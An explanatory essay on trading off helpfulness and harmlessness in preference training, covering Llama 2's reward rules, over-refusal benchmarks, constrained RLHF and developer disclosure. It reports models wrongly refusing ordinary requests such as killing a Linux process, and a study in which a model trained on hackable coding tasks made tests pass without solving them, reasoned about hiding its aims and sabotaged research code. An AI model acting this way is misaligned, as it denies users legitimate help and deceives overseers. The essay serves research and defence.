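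On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. If the prompt had no tag, the rule scored the other unsafe answers on helpfulness alone. Even an unsafe answer below the threshold could rank above a safe refusal, because the rule compares scores from two different models. For example, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would rank above a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

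To test whether safety training makes a model less helpful, Meta trained on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples each time and varied the number of safety examples from none to all of its roughly 100,000. With more safety examples, the safety scores rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta measured both with its own reward models, so the evidence is weaker than an independent test would provide.

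False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a candy. An average over ordinary prompts can therefore hide the problem almost completely.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) gives an example of this kind of failure, in which Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process, while Mistral's model gives the command. Each model had its own company's system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), so we can't tell from the example how much of the refusal came from training. Llama 2's reply began "As a helpful and respectful assistant", which suggests that the instructions played a part. Lambert also attributes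 such refusals partly to system prompts, and gives an example in which Claude 2.1 wouldn't explain how to kill Python processes on a server.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Researchers now have larger sets of borderline prompts. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest's creators found that overreaction to particular words is a main cause of false refusals.

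That paper tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Mentioning a legal context or claiming legal authority made them refuse more often. The paper cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had permission also increased refusals. This may be because developers train models to resist false claims of authority. Meta's raters, for instance, used such claims when they tried to provoke Llama 2. A model that learns to distrust every claim of authority will also refuse people who really have it.

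Models should refuse some requests, so a low refusal rate isn't always good. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and argues that refusal rates alone rank models incorrectly. Two models could each refuse 10% of the prompts, with one refusing the dangerous tenth and the other a harmless tenth. The benchmark therefore includes 15 separate prompts that models should refuse at least 95% of the time. Each prompt is tried five times, so a model can comply at most three times out of 75 and still meet this threshold.

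The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. For those 15 prompts, RefusalBench searches the first 600 characters for strong refusal phrases and also counts responses that a provider's filter blocked. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gave its human evaluators a broader definition, which included answers that seem helpful but withhold the main information. A page of vague safety advice would count as a refusal under this definition but might not in RefusalBench.

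*Refuse without Refusal* also tested a remedy, which was to remove the refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", from the safety examples used in training and keep only the reasons. It compared the resulting models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with models trained on both the statement and the reasons. Leaving out the statement could reduce false refusals because a model can easily associate a fixed phrase with a few alarming words, whereas a reason has to fit the request.

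Another remedy is to include over-refusal in the reward. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for answering a harmless prompt is the average of a helpfulness score and an AI judge's verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. This reward works only if the developer already knows which prompts are harmless. Lambert adds that over-refusal can be hard to remove after extensive preference training, and that starting again from the base model is often best.

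### A weight or a limit

A developer who scores help and harm separately still has to combine them. Suppose answer one scores 8 for help and 4 for harm, and answer two scores 5 for help and 1 for harm. A weighted sum subtracts w times the harm from the help:

answer one: 8 − 4w

answer two: 5 − w

Answer one wins if the weight w is below 1, and answer two wins if it is above 1. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes answer one 95% of the time when w is 0.9, but only 5% of the time when w is 1.1. A small error in the weight can reverse the model's behavior. Enough help can also make up for any amount of harm: even with w at 2, answer one would win if its help score rose above 11.

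With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on harm and trains the model to be as helpful as possible within it. If the limit is 2, answer one exceeds it, so answer two wins no matter how helpful answer one becomes. The developer has to choose the limit, but no longer has to decide how much help is worth one point of harm.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this idea to language models. Raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that does more of what the user asked ranks higher for helpfulness, and the other ranks higher for harmlessness. If raters had given only one overall preference, each would have had to decide which quality mattered more.

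The developers then train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They train the AI model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The training algorithm raises the weight on cost while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average cost is below.

A limit on average harm is weaker than a limit on the harm of every answer. Suppose a policy gives answer one a third of the time and answer two otherwise. Its average harm is exactly 2, so it meets the limit, and its average help is 6, compared with 5 for a policy that always gives answer two. The best policy under this limit therefore still gives the more harmful answer a third of the time. A developer who wants no answer to exceed the limit has to check each one, as Llama 2 did for some answers with its threshold.

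In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn safety from the preferences of people who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. They assume each person's reward has a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one, and so does a single reward model trained on unlimited data. For a sequence of ten actions, each with a personal reward between −1 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 20.

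Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task causes two problems. The learned reward also includes the majority's tastes, and the result is sensitive to how much weight the learned reward gets. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of behaviors that the raters approve of and restrict the system to those behaviors when it does the new task.

In six simulated control tasks, the two versions of the method reduced safety violations to 2% and 3% of the level reached with no safety signal. They earned 92% and 93% as much task reward as a method that was given the true safety rules. An equally weighted sum left 5% of the violations and earned 82% as much reward. The results were less encouraging in a small language test with a single query. The method avoided every harmful choice, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a system that ignored safety. The method also depends on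 raters agreeing about what is unsafe, which is unlikely for something like the biology prompts in RefusalBench.

### Whether safety has to cost helpfulness

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness arises inside the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, 2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which had been used to train more than 500 public reward models by October 2026. The models trained only on harmlessness comparisons favored refusing 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that deserved a refusal, but favored answering only 5.8% of the safe ones. Training on the harmlessness comparisons alone is therefore likely to cause severe over-refusal.

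Reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than those trained for only one. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. Copying these shared neurons' activity from the helpful model into the mixed one moved its scores in one direction, and copying it from the harmless model moved them in the opposite direction. The two goals therefore seem to compete for the same parts of the network. Larger networks may have less of this problem, since the 52-billion-parameter reward model in Anthropic's study handled both goals much better than small ones.

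In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, a safe answer has little else to help with. The researchers sampled up to 64 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and taking more samples didn't help. A model trained on such prompts can learn to fall back on a standard refusal.

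They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on different data:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety data only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, with pairs chosen from 16 answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training the model only for helpfulness made it less safe, and training it only for safety made it less helpful. Training for both at once, even with the ordinary method, made it safer and slightly more helpful than it was at the start, but it gained less helpfulness than it could have.

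Huang and colleagues used a language model to merge harmful requests with ordinary ones. A merged prompt might ask how to secure a home network and how to break into a neighbor's. The best answer helps with the first part and declines the second. After training on a mix that included merged prompts, the model gave harmless answers 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. With ordinary DPO on the mix without merged prompts, the harmless rate was 56.2% and the helpfulness win rate was 71.1%.

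This is good evidence that better prompts can reduce the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but not that they eliminate it. Huang and colleagues tested harmlessness on openly harmful requests and helpfulness on general ones. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that over-refused could have done well on both. Merging prompts also can't resolve how a model should respond when the same request could come from a researcher or from someone who wants to hurt people. Some trade-off is probably unavoidable there, because the model can't always tell which person is asking.

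### Safety in ordinary use

Preference training makes models much safer when people ask directly for something harmful. In Anthropic's 2022 study, raters found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful than from models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which were still very helpful. DPO also made a model accept far fewer harmful requests in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues.

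These are large effects. If a product received 1,000 harmful requests a day, the fall from 58% to 11% that Janiak and colleagues measured on one dataset would mean 110 harmful answers a day instead of 580. Critics of RLHF who focus on its failures can overlook this benefit. But these tests resemble the models' training conversations, and models now do much of their work in other settings.

### When reward hacking spreads

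In November 2025, Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that preference training can fix a model's behavior in chat but leave serious problems elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking, either through extra training documents or through its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to make the tests pass without solving the tasks.

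The model also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained it to. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the research in 12% of trials. It also cooperated with fictional people who had malicious plans.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but continued its misconduct in agent tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

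Three remedies were effective:

- **Preventing the reward hacking** kept the model from learning the behavior that had spread.
- **More varied safety training** extended RLHF beyond chat-style prompts to situations more like the agent tasks.
- **Inoculation prompting** told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. It still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

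The third result suggests that the model had come to associate cheating on tests with misconduct in general, and that permission to cheat weakened the association. Giving permission is a useful safeguard against hacks that a developer has missed, but the model still cheats on its tests.

The researchers chose exploitable tasks and told the model about the hacks, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for released models. The original reward also came from programs instead of human preferences. But the experiment is a strong argument against relying on preference training as a general fix, because that training corrected the model mainly in situations like those it covered. More varied prompts succeeded, so the problem is gaps in the training's coverage, which developers can reduce but can't easily rule out.

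### Corrupted labels and hostile prompts

Someone who supplies feedback can also deliberately mislabel answers, and ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random in their control tasks, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed. Deliberate mislabeling could be harder to notice, because the person can choose which labels to change. Developers can limit how many labels come from any one person, record who supplied each one, and test safety separately from general quality.

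Hostile prompts also remain a problem. Casper and colleagues observe that RLHF seems to improve average behavior but was not designed to protect against the worst case, and users have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of models trained with it. Meta had its raters write prompts meant to elicit unsafe responses from Llama 2 and used them in training. This helps against the approaches that raters think of, but other people will think of different ones.

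### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Because of limits like these, Casper and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that don't share the weaknesses of preference training, such as outside audits, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings and systems that flag unusual inputs.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested a safeguard that flags unusual prompts. They recorded their 52-billion-parameter model's internal activations on ordinary helpfulness prompts, then measured how far each new prompt's activations were from the usual pattern. Without any harmful examples, this measure ranked a harmful prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised that to 94%. The method doesn't depend on what raters approve of, so it can catch some prompts that preference training handles badly, but it also flags prompts that are unusual but harmless.

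Many chat products already use separate filters on users' prompts and the model's replies, according to Lambert. Filters can make over-refusal worse because harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. A developer should therefore measure refusals for the whole product, including its filters, and reserve the strictest filters for the most serious harms.

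### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge these risks better if they know how a developer gathered its feedback. Casper and colleagues ask developers to disclose:

- how they selected and trained raters, and how they chose the examples for them to judge
- what kind of feedback they collected, how they checked its quality and how consistent the raters were
- what they did to prevent corrupted labels, if the feedback came from a public product
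- how they fitted the reward model, how they treated disagreement and how well the reward model performed
- what they found when they tested and audited the finished model, including any failures they still expect

They accept that some details could help others build dangerous systems, and suggest that developers share those privately with auditors.

Some of the older reports covered much of this list. OpenAI published its InstructGPT raters' backgrounds and how often they agreed. For Llama 2, Meta reported the number of comparisons it collected (1,418,091), its reward models' accuracy and the rule that combined their scores. It did not release the comparisons. Anthropic published comparisons from its 2022 study, which let other researchers trace the over-refusal to the study's labels.

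Such openness is now rare. As Lambert points out, the leading commercial developers keep the details of their training private, and no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data and collection methods. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec don't reveal who judged the answers, how often those people disagreed or what the companies did about corrupted feedback.
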